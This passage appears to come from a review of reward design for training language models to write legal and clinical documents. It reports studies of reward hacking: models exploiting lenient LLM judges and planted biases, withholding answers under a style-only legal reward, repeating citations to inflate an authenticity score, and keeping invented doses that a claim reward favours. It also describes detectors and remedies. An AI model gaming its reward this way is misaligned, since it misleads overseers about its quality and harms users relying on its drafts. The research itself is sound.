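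Preferences still shaped the final models, because the developers trained them with DPO first and then with automatic checks. In the second stage, the 8-billion-parameter model's scores rose from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K and from 81.1 to 82.4 on IFEval, while its safety average fell from 87.2 to 85.5. A preference model was also the best starting point for the value model, which estimates expected reward during training.

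The developers also found that models scored much lower on formal requirements outside a well-known test. That test, IFEval, covers 25 kinds of countable requirement, and the team wrote 52 new kinds for a second test. The final 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.4 on IFEval and 24.3 on the new test, and the other models the team tried showed similar gaps. The team suspects that models learn the particular requirements in IFEval, though the new ones may also be harder. Still, a drafting model that has learned to include the clauses one court requires may not follow another court's list.

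*Hybrid Reinforcement* reached a more favourable result with HERO, a method that uses the check to sort answers into groups and preference scores to vary the rewards within each group. In its main experiment, failing answers get rewards between −0.05 and +0.05, and passing answers get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the preference scores vary widely.

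The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 mathematics problems whose answers the check could confirm. The table gives the model's average score on four benchmarks that a program can grade, and its score on HardVerify-Math, whose answers are hard to check by rule.

| Reward | Four checkable benchmarks | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score only | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Check only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
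| Weighted sum, best of three weightings | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Preference score within groups | 62.0 | 73.2 |

A plain weighted sum did about as well as the check alone, and two of the three weightings did worse on both measures. Grouping accounts for most of HERO's gain, since HERO still scored 60.8 and 69.4 without the extra weight on some problems. Using a preference model with 72 billion parameters instead of 7 billion made little difference. HERO's advantage was smaller for a second model, which scored lower on HardVerify-Math with HERO (28.4) than with the check alone (31.6).

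Ranking the failing answers helped more than ranking the passing ones, probably because the checks rejected many correct answers for their format. The researchers compared rule-based checkers on 750 answers to hard-to-check problems, and the best one passed no wrong answers but only 68.4% of the right ones. The failing group therefore contained good answers, and the preference score could identify some of them. In legal drafting, ranking the failing answers would help only if the citation check often rejected genuine cases, for example because of unusual formatting. Otherwise it would mainly favour well-written drafts that cite invented cases.

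The same researchers also trained on preference scores alone. On problems that the check couldn't confirm, the average score rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on a separate mathematics test was about 75% at step 50, below 20% at step 100 and effectively zero at step 150. On problems that the check could confirm, accuracy rose to about 80% and stayed there, even though the reward still came only from the preference model. DeepSeek limited this kind of risk in its R1 reasoning model by using preference rewards only briefly, late in training.

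### When preference scores help

These results conflict less than they seem to. Peng and colleagues added checks to a preference model, whereas *Tulu 3* added preference scores to a check. In both cases, the check supplied the information about correctness. GSM8K measures only the final answer, which the check can verify directly, so a general preference score adds little and can rank wrong answers above correct ones.

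HERO's check missed many correct answers, so a second signal could add more. Its "preference" score also came from a model trained to tell correct mathematics from incorrect, rather than to predict which answers people like. Even so, the score helped much more when it could not override the check.

A preference score would determine much of a motion's rating, but a general preference model hasn't been trained to score legal arguments the way HERO's model was trained to score mathematics. Among motions that pass every check, its scores would mostly reflect how well each one reads.

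Developers can also combine the signals by giving each kind of task its own reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes an experiment that used verifiable rewards for problems with a definite answer and rubric rewards for open questions. The combination did better than either reward alone.

### Rubric rewards

For professional writing, many developers now use a rubric, a written list of criteria that an LLM judge uses to score each draft. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write the rubric from a question and a reference answer. The model's instructions define four categories of criteria. Essential criteria cover critical facts and safety checks, and omitting one "invalidates the response". Important criteria cover reasoning and completeness, optional criteria cover style or extra depth, and pitfall criteria cover common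 mistakes and omissions. Each criterion also gets a weight.

The judge then marks each criterion as met or not met. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the draft meets:

R = Σ wₖ·sₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise. A rubric for the discharge summary of the patient with heart failure might have these four criteria:

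| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the furosemide dose as 40 mg once a day | Essential | 5 |
| Gives the date of the next blood test and the reason for it | Important | 3 |
| Mentions that potassium fell during the week | Pitfall | 2 |
| Fits on one page | Optional | 1 |

A one-page summary with the right dose and a date for the blood test, but no reason for the test and no mention of potassium, earns (5 + 1)/11 = 6/11. A summary that wrongly gives the dose as 400 mg but meets the other three criteria gets the same score. By definition, an answer that misses an essential item is invalid, but the weighted sum does not enforce this, so an essential criterion also needs a gate.

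Rubrics for medical and legal work already exist. For example, HealthBench has physicians' criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. But writing a good rubric takes reference material. Gupta and Joshi report that models scored 35.9 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics written with reference answers, and 32.0 when trained on rubrics written without them. They also describe a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialised preference models on a standard test but trained better models. So a test on answer pairs, like the one behind RewardAgent's 72.5%, does not fully predict how well a reward will work in training.

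### Undeserved credit from the judge

With a rubric reward, the judge can credit a draft for criteria it doesn't meet, and the rubric can omit things that matter. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured each fault separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric.

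One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the other used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers against the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

Every 25 training iterations, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

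This was hard to predict from the initial error rate, since GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only 10.3% of all criteria on the medical questions before training. The increase matches the theoretical prediction that training favours whatever a check wrongly accepts. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern under the weak judge.

The medical model trained with the weak judge also declined in actual quality. Its score on HealthBench, which was not used in training, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

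Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some. A judge that makes this mistake would credit the blood-test criterion when the summary gives a date but no reason, which would raise the first summary's reward from 0.55 to 0.82. In 34.6% of cases, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or never stated. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related but different claim, or an answer that was merely on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into single facts should therefore help with either judge, although the team did not test this.

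### What the rubric leaves out

A stronger judge did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when it did not.

On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The answers grew longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

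The likely cause is how the rubrics distribute weight. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or confirm that something is absent carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Listing the facts a good answer should include is easier than listing every way an answer might mislead, which nobody can do. Even HealthBench, whose criteria were written by physicians, puts 76.1% of its weight on things that should be present.

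Drafting rubrics will tend to have the same imbalance, since required clauses and standard warnings are easy to write down. A drafting tool could then gain reward by listing every conceivable risk in a consent form, even if this keeps the patient from finding the important ones. A claim-precision check would catch invented risks but would not penalize a long list of true ones.

The evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the decline stopped. They also ran each configuration only once, and the panel consists of language models, which may share the judges' faults. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment where this happened, in which models trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to produce answers that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation. These models won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing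 benchmark.

### Planted biases

LLM judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases instead. An LLM judge scored each answer against its rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 to the reward if the answer had a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a fixed format, phrases that wish the reader well, and praise of the answer itself. The researchers could then see when the scores with and without the bonus diverged.

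The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on general instructions and, separately, on HealthBench, one feature at a time. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. It did not learn the good wishes on general instructions or the fixed format on HealthBench, perhaps because it rarely produced them there.

To explain the timing in the other six, Wang and colleagues calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 training steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in answers that did the task well.

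| Rewarded feature | Training data | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise of the answer | General instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Praise of the answer | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Fixed format | General instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Good wishes | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | General instructions | 1.09 | 116 |

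The model generally found a shortcut sooner if the feature it exploited already tended to accompany good answers. Training on the task then reinforced that feature along with the good work. In legal drafting, a likely example would be phrases used in well-supported arguments, such as "courts have consistently held". Good briefs contain such phrases, so a grader that scores them highly would reward good arguments at first but would later reward the phrases even when no support accompanies them.

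Hacking reduced performance even though the bonus was only part of the reward. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. After training with the bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1. On Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark graded by a language model, some of the hacked models lost little or nothing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also gave higher scores for the same features.

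### Remedies for hacked rubrics

The remedy with the best evidence is a stronger judge. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, it roughly halved the decline in overall quality in the medical runs and reduced the decline even more in science. Stronger judges cost more, which is one reason developers still use weaker ones.

Stopping early limits the damage, but the judge's own score can't show when to stop, because it goes on rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how probable it finds those same answers without the rubric:

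gap = average of [ log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question and rubric) ] per token

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted. With the weak judge, it peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's highest rubric score. But the gap tracks only how well the model follows the rubric. With the stronger judge, it kept improving until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric.

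Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that searches the training records for reward hacking. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores but not the planted bonus, and it compares early answers with late ones to find a feature that has become more common. It detected all six cases and located the start of each to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three. The agent does not correct the reward, so a developer still has to decide what to change.

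Other remedies change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so the model doesn't train on a fixed rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) checks the rubric for defects and repairs them before training begins. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to criteria that penalise errors, adding more of them and updating the rubric as the model changes, but they did not test these suggestions. For a discharge summary, a criterion that penalises errors might deduct points for any diagnosis the record doesn't support. The judge would then have to compare the whole summary with the record, which is harder than confirming that a heading or a dose is present.

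## Training experiments on legal text

Researchers who train models on legal text have mostly used questions with a known answer, such as which section of a statute applies or whether a statement is hearsay. A program can grade the legal conclusion in these answers, which it can't do for a motion. The experiments are still relevant to drafting because several of them reward things a motion needs, including real citations and reasoning that supports the conclusion.

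### A reward for citing the right law

Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, trained three models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions on Thai corporate and commercial law. Each prompt contained a question and up to ten sections of law that a search system had retrieved. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer and a list of citations. GRPO then used a citation reward with three steps:

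1. A response earns up to 1 point for following the required format.
2. If the format is right, the response earns up to 0.5 for citing only sections that appear in the prompt.
3. If it passes both steps, it earns between 0 and 1 for citing the correct sections, measured by F1.

F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of cited sections that are correct and R is the share of correct sections that the response cites. Suppose two sections answer the question, and the model cites both plus an irrelevant one from the prompt. Then P is 2/3, R is 1 and F1 is 0.8, so the reward is 2.3. If the irrelevant section was not in the prompt, the response fails the second step and earns only the point for format.

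Because the steps act as a gate, correct citations can't make up for an invented one. A response with no citations earns nothing from the third step, because its F1 is 0. But the second step checks citations against the prompt, not the statute book, so it counts a real section as invented if the search missed it.

The researchers also rewarded answer quality using one of two scores, neither of which measures what readers prefer. One was a similarity score from an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The other came from an LLM judge, which assessed how much of a reference answer the response covered and whether the response contradicted it.

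The table shows results for OpenThaiGPT, the model on which the team tried every combination. Coverage is the share of the reference answer that the response contains, as judged by GPT-4o. The tax questions come from complex rulings that the team used only for testing.

| Training | Commercial law: citation F1 | Commercial law: coverage | Tax: citation F1 | Tax: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.430 | 0.556 | 0.185 | 0.337 |
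| Imitating reference answers | 0.561 | 0.593 | 0.104 | 0.327 |
| Citation reward only | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.166 | 0.313 |
| Citation reward and similarity | 0.702 | 0.721 | 0.248 | 0.250 |
| Citation reward and judge | 0.720 | 0.668 | 0.209 | 0.367 |
| Citation reward, similarity and judge | 0.691 | 0.611 | 0.183 | 0.307 |

On commercial law, the citation reward alone improved the citations but left the answers slightly worse than before training. Adding either answer reward improved both the citations and the answers. This differs from the *Tulu 3* result, where adding preference scores to a check on mathematics brought no gain. A likely reason is that the Thai answer rewards compare each response with a correct answer, which a general preference score does not. Using the two answer rewards together worked less well than using either alone, perhaps because the researchers added them without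 adjusting their scales.

The gains carried over poorly to tax law. Imitation training lowered citation F1 for all three models. Reward training raised it for the two models with extra training on Thai text, but lowered it for the general-purpose one, from 0.211 to 0.156 with the similarity reward and to 0.168 with the judge reward. On the tax questions, similarity to the reference answer was almost unrelated to coverage, which may explain why OpenThaiGPT's coverage fell when similarity was part of its reward. Scores on these questions also varied between runs (OpenThaiGPT's coverage had a standard deviation of about 0.05 before training), so small differences mean little. The judge reward was more robust on coverage, but each training run took 264 GPU-hours, compared with 104 for the similarity reward.

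The best trained model scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on citation F1 for commercial law (0.720 against 0.714), but GPT-4o covered far more of the reference answers (0.852 against 0.668). A developer of a motion-drafting tool could copy the first two steps of the reward by supplying a fixed set of authorities and penalising any citation outside it. For the third step, someone would have to compile a list of the correct authorities for every training prompt.

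### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, studied the opposite case, a reward that measures only style. It counts citations, legal jargon and words:

r = 1.0·c + 0.7·j + 0.3·w

Here c, j and w are the three counts, each measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average and limited to the range −3 to 3. The formula does not depend on whether the response is correct.

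The experiment used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 476 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. The model had instructions to end each response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The table compares its responses to 320 other questions before and after training.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, counting a missing answer as wrong | 0.500 | 0.072 |
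| Share of responses with an answer line | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy when the model answered | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per response | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Jargon terms per response | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The missing answers account for the whole fall in accuracy, since 0.109 × 0.657 is about 0.072. Accuracy dropped on all 16 types of question and fell to zero on nine of them. In one example about a consumer contract, the original model answered correctly in two words, while the trained model wrote 203 words about clauses that keep the rest of a contract in force when one provision is invalid, without answering the question.

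It is unclear whether the model could still reason about the questions after training. Its accuracy of 65.7% comes from only about 35 answers, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 79%. On a separate set of 84 questions, the trained model answered only five and got one right.

### Why leaving out the answer can pay

Sahoo and Shenk also prove that withholding an answer is optimal under this reward. They assume that the number of citations, the amount of jargon and the length of a response don't depend on whether it contains an answer. A model that never answers then gets at least as much reward as any other model with the same average style. It gets more than a model that sometimes gives short answers, because short answers score low on all three measures.

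The first part of this result is a tie between answering and not answering, because adding "Answer: Yes" to a long essay leaves the reward unchanged. A model that writes long essays and answers every question would therefore also be optimal. The proof shows that the reward doesn't favor answering, but it doesn't show that training must produce a model that leaves questions unanswered.

In the experiment, a limit on length probably broke the tie. Responses could contain at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words), but the reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, which would not fit within that limit. The average response grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half. Because the answer had to come last, a response that reached the limit too early had no room for it. The model may have learned to avoid answering, or the limit may have cut the answers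 off. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would distinguish the two explanations, but Sahoo and Shenk leave this to future work.

One remedy is to add a correctness term worth +w for a right answer, −w for a wrong one and 0 for none. Adding a correct answer to a given long response then raises the total score at any positive w. A short correct answer needs a larger w to compete. A bare "Answer: Yes" has a style score of about −1.1, while responses in the second half of training averaged about 1.0, so w must exceed roughly 2 for the bare answer to outscore an average response that gives no answer.

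That calculation assumes that the model's short answer is always correct. If it is correct 55.6% of the time, as it was before training, the correctness term adds an average of only (0.556 − 0.444)·w, or 0.112·w, to the score of a short answer. The weight w would then have to exceed about 19 for a short answer to score higher than a long evasion.

Sahoo and Shenk also suggest a penalty for giving no answer and estimate that 0.5 would be enough. This could lead a model to add an answer to a long response, but it is too small to close the gap of 2 for a short one. They also recommend the simpler changes of asking for the answer first and capping the length reward below the token limit.

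A motion can be evasive in the same way. It might discuss the limitation period at length and cite genuine cases without ever stating the date the period began. It would still pass citation and clause checks, so a developer who wants the motion to state that date has to check for it.

### How far the result extends

The experiment used one model, one random seed and one set of weights. It also used hand-made style features in place of a preference model, which is an extreme substitution. A preference model trained on people's choices should penalise a response that never answers more than these features do, because people comparing two responses would usually notice the missing answer. A milder version of the problem is still plausible, because Bharadwaj and colleagues found that preference models favour jargon and vagueness more than people do.

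Accuracy on the set of 84 questions also began to fall early, dropping from 50.0% to 33.3% between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while the measured KL divergence from the starting model was still below 0.01. At the weight Sahoo and Shenk gave it, the drift penalty was then negligible compared with the gain in reward.

Their attempt to monitor the problem failed too. The score they designed to detect responses that look lawyerly whatever their content depended almost entirely on length. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score could no longer distinguish between them.

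Sahoo and Shenk then audited the citations with a program that extracted 12 case names, eight of them distinct, from the responses to the 84 questions. All 12 passed a format test, which required only that each party's name have at least three letters. One name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times. Another, *Bowers v. Hardy*, resembles the real Supreme Court case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. The program kept only one word per party, so "Shoe v. Washington" probably referred to the real case *International Shoe v. Washington*. The audit doesn't show how many of the cases were invented, because a format test can't distinguish real cases from invented ones.

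The format test for full citations can also reject genuine ones. It accepts volume numbers only up to 600, but *DiGiovanni v. Traylor Bros.*, a 1992 appeals court decision, is in volume 959 of its series.

### Raising the score by repeating genuine citations

Sahoo and Shenk recommend rewarding only citations that a case-law database confirms. An experiment on Chinese law shows that this would remove one shortcut but leave another. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used a statute-authenticity reward equal to the share of a response's statute citations that are genuine. A genuine citation has the right name and article number, and its quoted text appears in the official version. A response with no citations gets 0.

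The team started with a model already trained on legal examples, then trained it further with GRPO, using both this reward and rewards for correct legal results.

| Model | Authenticity reward | Score for applying the right statutes | Citations per response | Mentions of each correct, relevant statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.542 | 0.667 | 3.18 | 1.21 |
| Authenticity reward on throughout | 0.934 | 0.669 | 12.46 | 4.87 |
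| Authenticity reward switched off when it stopped helping | 0.761 | 0.681 | 4.27 | 1.48 |

When the reward was on throughout training, the model repeatedly cited the same genuine statutes. Suppose a response cites two real articles and one invented one, for a reward of 2/3. If it cites each real article five times, ten of its eleven citations are genuine and the reward rises to 0.91. The invented article is still there but lowers the reward less, as happens with any check that measures a proportion.

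Repetition could explain much of the increase. Before reward training, about 1.5 of the 3.18 citations in an average response failed the check. If the same 1.5 had failed out of 12.46 citations, the genuine share would have risen to about 0.88. The actual share of 0.934 implies about 0.8 failures per response, so fabrication probably fell as well. This calculation is only approximate because it treats an average of shares as a share of totals.

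Counting each distinct statute once would stop this form of repetition, because the response in the example would stay at 2/3. A model could still add real but irrelevant statutes. Failing any response that contains an invented statute would remove the benefit of both tactics. Hu and colleagues tested neither change and instead limited how long the model trains on each check.

### Switching checks off during training

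Their method, LABPO, separates primary rewards from auxiliary checks. The primary rewards match the final test measures, such as accuracy and F1, and stay on throughout training. The six auxiliary checks cover response layout, data format, citation format, formal style, whether the cited statutes are real, and whether they support the conclusion. LLM judges score style and support for the conclusion. The other four scores come from rules, formulas and a statute database.

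Only one auxiliary check is active at a time. Every 100 training steps, the system scores the model on separate questions with known answers. If the best score rises by less than 0.0005 over four tests, the system switches the check off, restores the best version of the model from that period and turns on the next check. After the sixth check, training continues with the primary rewards alone.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on ChJGBench, a set of 3,462 real Chinese cases. The tasks include identifying the applicable statutes, justifying the judgment and predicting a fine or prison term. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 0.6406 to 0.7667 after supervised training on past cases, and LABPO then raised it to 0.7786. The supervised stage therefore improved the average more than ten times as much as the reward training did.

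| Reward training after the supervised stage | ChJGBench average |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7667 |
| Primary rewards only | 0.7684 |
| Primary rewards and all six checks throughout | 0.7671 |
| Checks switched off in turn, without restoring the best version | 0.7718 |
| Full LABPO | 0.7786 |

Using all six checks did no better than using none, and either way the model barely improved on the supervised stage. These differences are small, and the researchers don't report how much they vary across repeated runs. In a separate experiment that gives some idea of the uncertainty, the team trained the original model with the checks in five different orders, and the averages ranged from 0.6671 to 0.6735, a gap of 0.0064. LABPO's lead of 0.0102 over primary rewards alone is larger than that gap, but the difference between using all six checks and none is much smaller. On two other sets of legal tasks,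 LABPO improved the average by more, from 0.759 to 0.789 and from 0.777 to 0.826.

LABPO can add up to 80% more training steps in the worst case, because restoring an earlier version of the model means repeating some training. It also depends on test questions with known answers to show when a check has stopped helping. For motions or contracts, a developer would need lawyers or a trustworthy judge to score the model's output instead. LABPO responds only to a lack of progress, so it limits reward hacking without identifying it. With LABPO, the model still cited more statutes per response than before (4.27 against 3.18).

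### Rewards for legal reasoning

Two other projects add a measure of reasoning to a reward for the correct answer. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions in Chinese law. An LLM judge gave the reasoning 0, 1 or 2 points for legal validity, according to how well it agreed with the standard answer. The total reward was

R = 0.9·(correct answer) + 0.1·(format) + 0.1·(legal validity)

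A correctly formatted wrong answer could earn at most 0.3, even with full marks for validity, while a right answer in the correct format earned at least 1.0, so persuasive reasoning couldn't make up for a wrong choice. Cai and colleagues report that the judge's score led to faster learning and higher accuracy, but they show this only in a plot of one training comparison. They also did not analyse the model's reasoning step by step, so it is uncertain whether the reasoning improved.

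*LegalΔ* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the two measures instead of adding them. It scores the answer against the known result, then multiplies that score by a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the reasoning makes the model more confident in its answer. An answer that scores 0 for correctness gets nothing from this part of the reward, however confident the model is, and a correct answer gets half its score if the reasoning adds no confidence.

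In a test with a 14-billion-parameter model, the multiplier raised the average over five tasks from 70.5 to 73.5. Most of the gain came from predicting prison sentences, where accuracy rose from 56.2% to 67.1%. Accuracy in calculating amounts of money was slightly lower with the multiplier. But a bad argument can also make a model more certain of a correct answer, so confidence is not evidence that the reasoning is legally sound.

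### Law written as a program

A reward can check legal conclusions more strictly if the law itself is in a form that a computer can run. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose training a language model to translate statutes and precedents into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language for legislation. A small, separate program would check each translation and supply the reward, which has three tiers:

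- Full marks go to a translation that is consistent in its types and passes a set of tests. Consistent types mean, for example, that the translation never adds a date to a sum of money.
- A translation with consistent types that fails some required condition earns partial credit.
- A translation with inconsistent types earns nothing.

The tests would come from legal commentaries and worked examples. Experts would correct difficult translations, and the corrected versions would become new training material.

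Heydari and Leowald distinguish two levels of guarantee. Where the law leaves no room for judgment, the system could prove that a result follows from the rules as written in the program. Their example is calculating deadlines under German law. Suppose an event on 30 January 2026 starts a period of one month. February has no 30th day, so the period ends on Saturday the 28th, and the deadline moves to Monday, 2 March. A program can apply each of these rules without a language model.

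Where the law requires judgment, the system would guarantee only the structure of the argument. For example, when a US court asks whether an activity substantially affects interstate commerce, it considers five factors, including whether the activity is economic. The checker could confirm that an argument addresses all five in a valid order, but not that the activity is economic. Heydari and Leowald expect the area requiring judgment to shrink as courts decide more cases, though that depends on translating those decisions and the facts of new cases in enough detail.

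Heydari and Leowald describe the reward as impossible to game in the relevant sense, because the checker never rewards a translation it can't certify. This is too strong as a claim about legal correctness. If no test involves the end of a month, a translation that omits the rule for short months passes and receives the full reward. Training would then reinforce an error that passes every time. They acknowledge that a program can contain the wrong rule, and suggest generating more test inputs automatically and placing the code beside the statute for experts to review. But someone still has to know the right result for each new input.

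The proposal is untested as a whole, and the paper includes no comparison with existing legal systems. The evidence for its first step is also limited. In a study the paper cites, GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala with valid syntax 88.8% of the time, but a translation with valid syntax can still misstate the law. A model trained this way would write programs rather than motions. A drafting tool could use those programs to check a deadline or a tax calculation, but its prose would need a separate reward.

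### Training on full legal documents

None of these experiments trained a model to write a complete contract, brief or patent application, and none combined scores learned from lawyers' choices between drafts with a check on citations. Hu and colleagues came closest to full documents, because their supervised examples used answers taken from court records, averaging about 900 tokens. But they measured the results mainly by comparing separate parts, such as statutes and fines, with the original judgment.

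Training on full documents needs a reward that works without a single correct answer, since two good motions can make different arguments. *LexReward* (2026) offers a possible component of such a reward. It uses rubrics to score three aspects of a legal response: style; the treatment of parties, facts, statutes and decisions; and whether the reasoning is complete, correct, well ordered and free of repetition. *LexReward* uses these scores to build pairs of better and worse responses, trains a model on the pairs with DPO, and reports improvement on all three aspects. It also trains a separate reward model for each aspect. Reinforcement learning with each reward model improved the aspect it measured, and the reward models needed no reference answer to score a new response.

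With separate scores, a developer could give style less weight than statutes, or withhold any reward from drafts that score below a minimum for reasoning. However, the pairs reflect the rubrics rather than lawyers' own choices between drafts. A reward model trained on them can therefore have the same problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found with medical rubrics, where answers met the written criteria better but became worse overall.

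## Training experiments on clinical text

A clinical note is easier to check than a legal motion because most of what it should contain comes from one conversation between doctor and patient. Researchers have therefore trained models to write whole notes, usually in the SOAP format. This format has sections for what the patient reports (subjective), what the doctor finds (objective), the assessment and the plan.

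### Rewarding claims that match the conversation

Jhaveri and colleagues, a team at Oracle Health, trained an open model with 8 billion parameters to write SOAP notes that score well on claim precision and claim recall. GPT-4o, which checked the claims, first listed the facts in each conversation, and the team stored these lists for use with every new draft. The reward was ten times the F1 of the two measures:

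r = 10 · 2PR / (P + R)

P is claim precision and R is claim recall. Suppose the patient with heart failure comes back for a check-up and the conversation contains eight facts. The model writes three drafts, and GRPO subtracts their average reward, 6.94, from each draft's reward.

| Draft | Precision | Recall | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: four of the facts and an invented dose | 4/5 | 4/8 | 6.15 | −0.79 |
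| B: the same four facts, nothing invented | 4/4 | 4/8 | 6.67 | −0.27 |
| C: six of the facts and the invented dose | 6/7 | 6/8 | 8.00 | +1.06 |

Training reinforces draft C, including its invented dose, and makes the only error-free draft less likely. Removing the dose from draft A raises its reward by 0.52, while adding two true facts raises it by 1.85. Those facts could be trivial, because every claim counts equally.

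In a second version of the experiment, the reward dropped to 0 whenever F1 fell below 0.6. A draft with three of the eight facts and the invented dose has an F1 of 0.5, so its reward would be 0. Drafts A and C would keep their rewards. This gate excludes notes that are poor overall, but a good note with one dangerous error can still pass. Catching that error would require a separate gate on, for example, unsupported claims about medication.

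### What the claim reward achieved

The team trained on 800 conversations and tested on 200 others from the same collection. It also tested on ACI-Bench, a separate set of doctor-patient conversations not used in training.

| Test set | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection | Before training | 0.8436 | 0.6460 | 0.7317 |
| Same collection | After training | 0.8987 | 0.6919 | 0.7819 |
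| ACI-Bench | Before training | 0.8861 | 0.6521 | 0.7528 |
| ACI-Bench | After training | 0.9081 | 0.6965 | 0.7876 |

On the first set, the share of unsupported claims fell from about 16% to 10%. The trained model still left out roughly three in ten of the listed facts, though some of those facts may not belong in a note.

With the gate, F1 reached 0.7800 and 0.7824 after two passes through the training data instead of three. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that the gate speeds up training. But they give no score for the ungated model after two passes, so it may have been just as good by then.

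The larger problem is that the main measure is also the training reward. GPT-4o checked the claims for both, so some of the gain could come from notes that benefit from GPT-4o's particular mistakes. Storing the fact lists keeps one input constant, but GPT-4o still has to interpret each new note. The model's instructions also stated that its notes would be judged by an F1 score and that its goal was to maximise this score.

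The team also had GPT-5 compare clinical notes that the model wrote before and after training on ACI-Bench. GPT-5 more often preferred the trained model's notes for completeness and brevity, and it counted fewer omissions and invented statements in them. It often rated the notes as tied on organisation. It preferred each model almost equally often on factuality, although the paper's abstract lists factuality among the gains. The comparison wasn't blind, because the prompt labelled one note "Base" and the other "GRPO".

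Jhaveri and colleagues left a preference model out of the reward because such models are expensive to build and may miss what matters in a clinical narrative. As a result, nothing in the reward favours notes that a doctor can read quickly. GPT-5's judgements suggest that readability did not get worse, but the training was short, and no clinician compared the notes.

### Rewards for clinical importance

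Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026), in *ASCRIBE*, tried to make a model focus on the most important facts. Their model first lists the facts in a Thai consultation, each with a supporting quotation and one of six levels of importance. The top three levels are for facts that affect the diagnosis, facts that affect treatment, and facts that clinical standards require, such as drug allergies, and the lowest is for irrelevant facts. The model then writes the note from the consultation and the list.

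GRPO training used five rewards, each between 0 and 1:

- how well the listed facts match a reference list, measured by F1
- the share of listed facts with the right level of importance
- whether the note has the required format
- the share of reference facts that the note contains
- the share of the note's statements that the conversation supports

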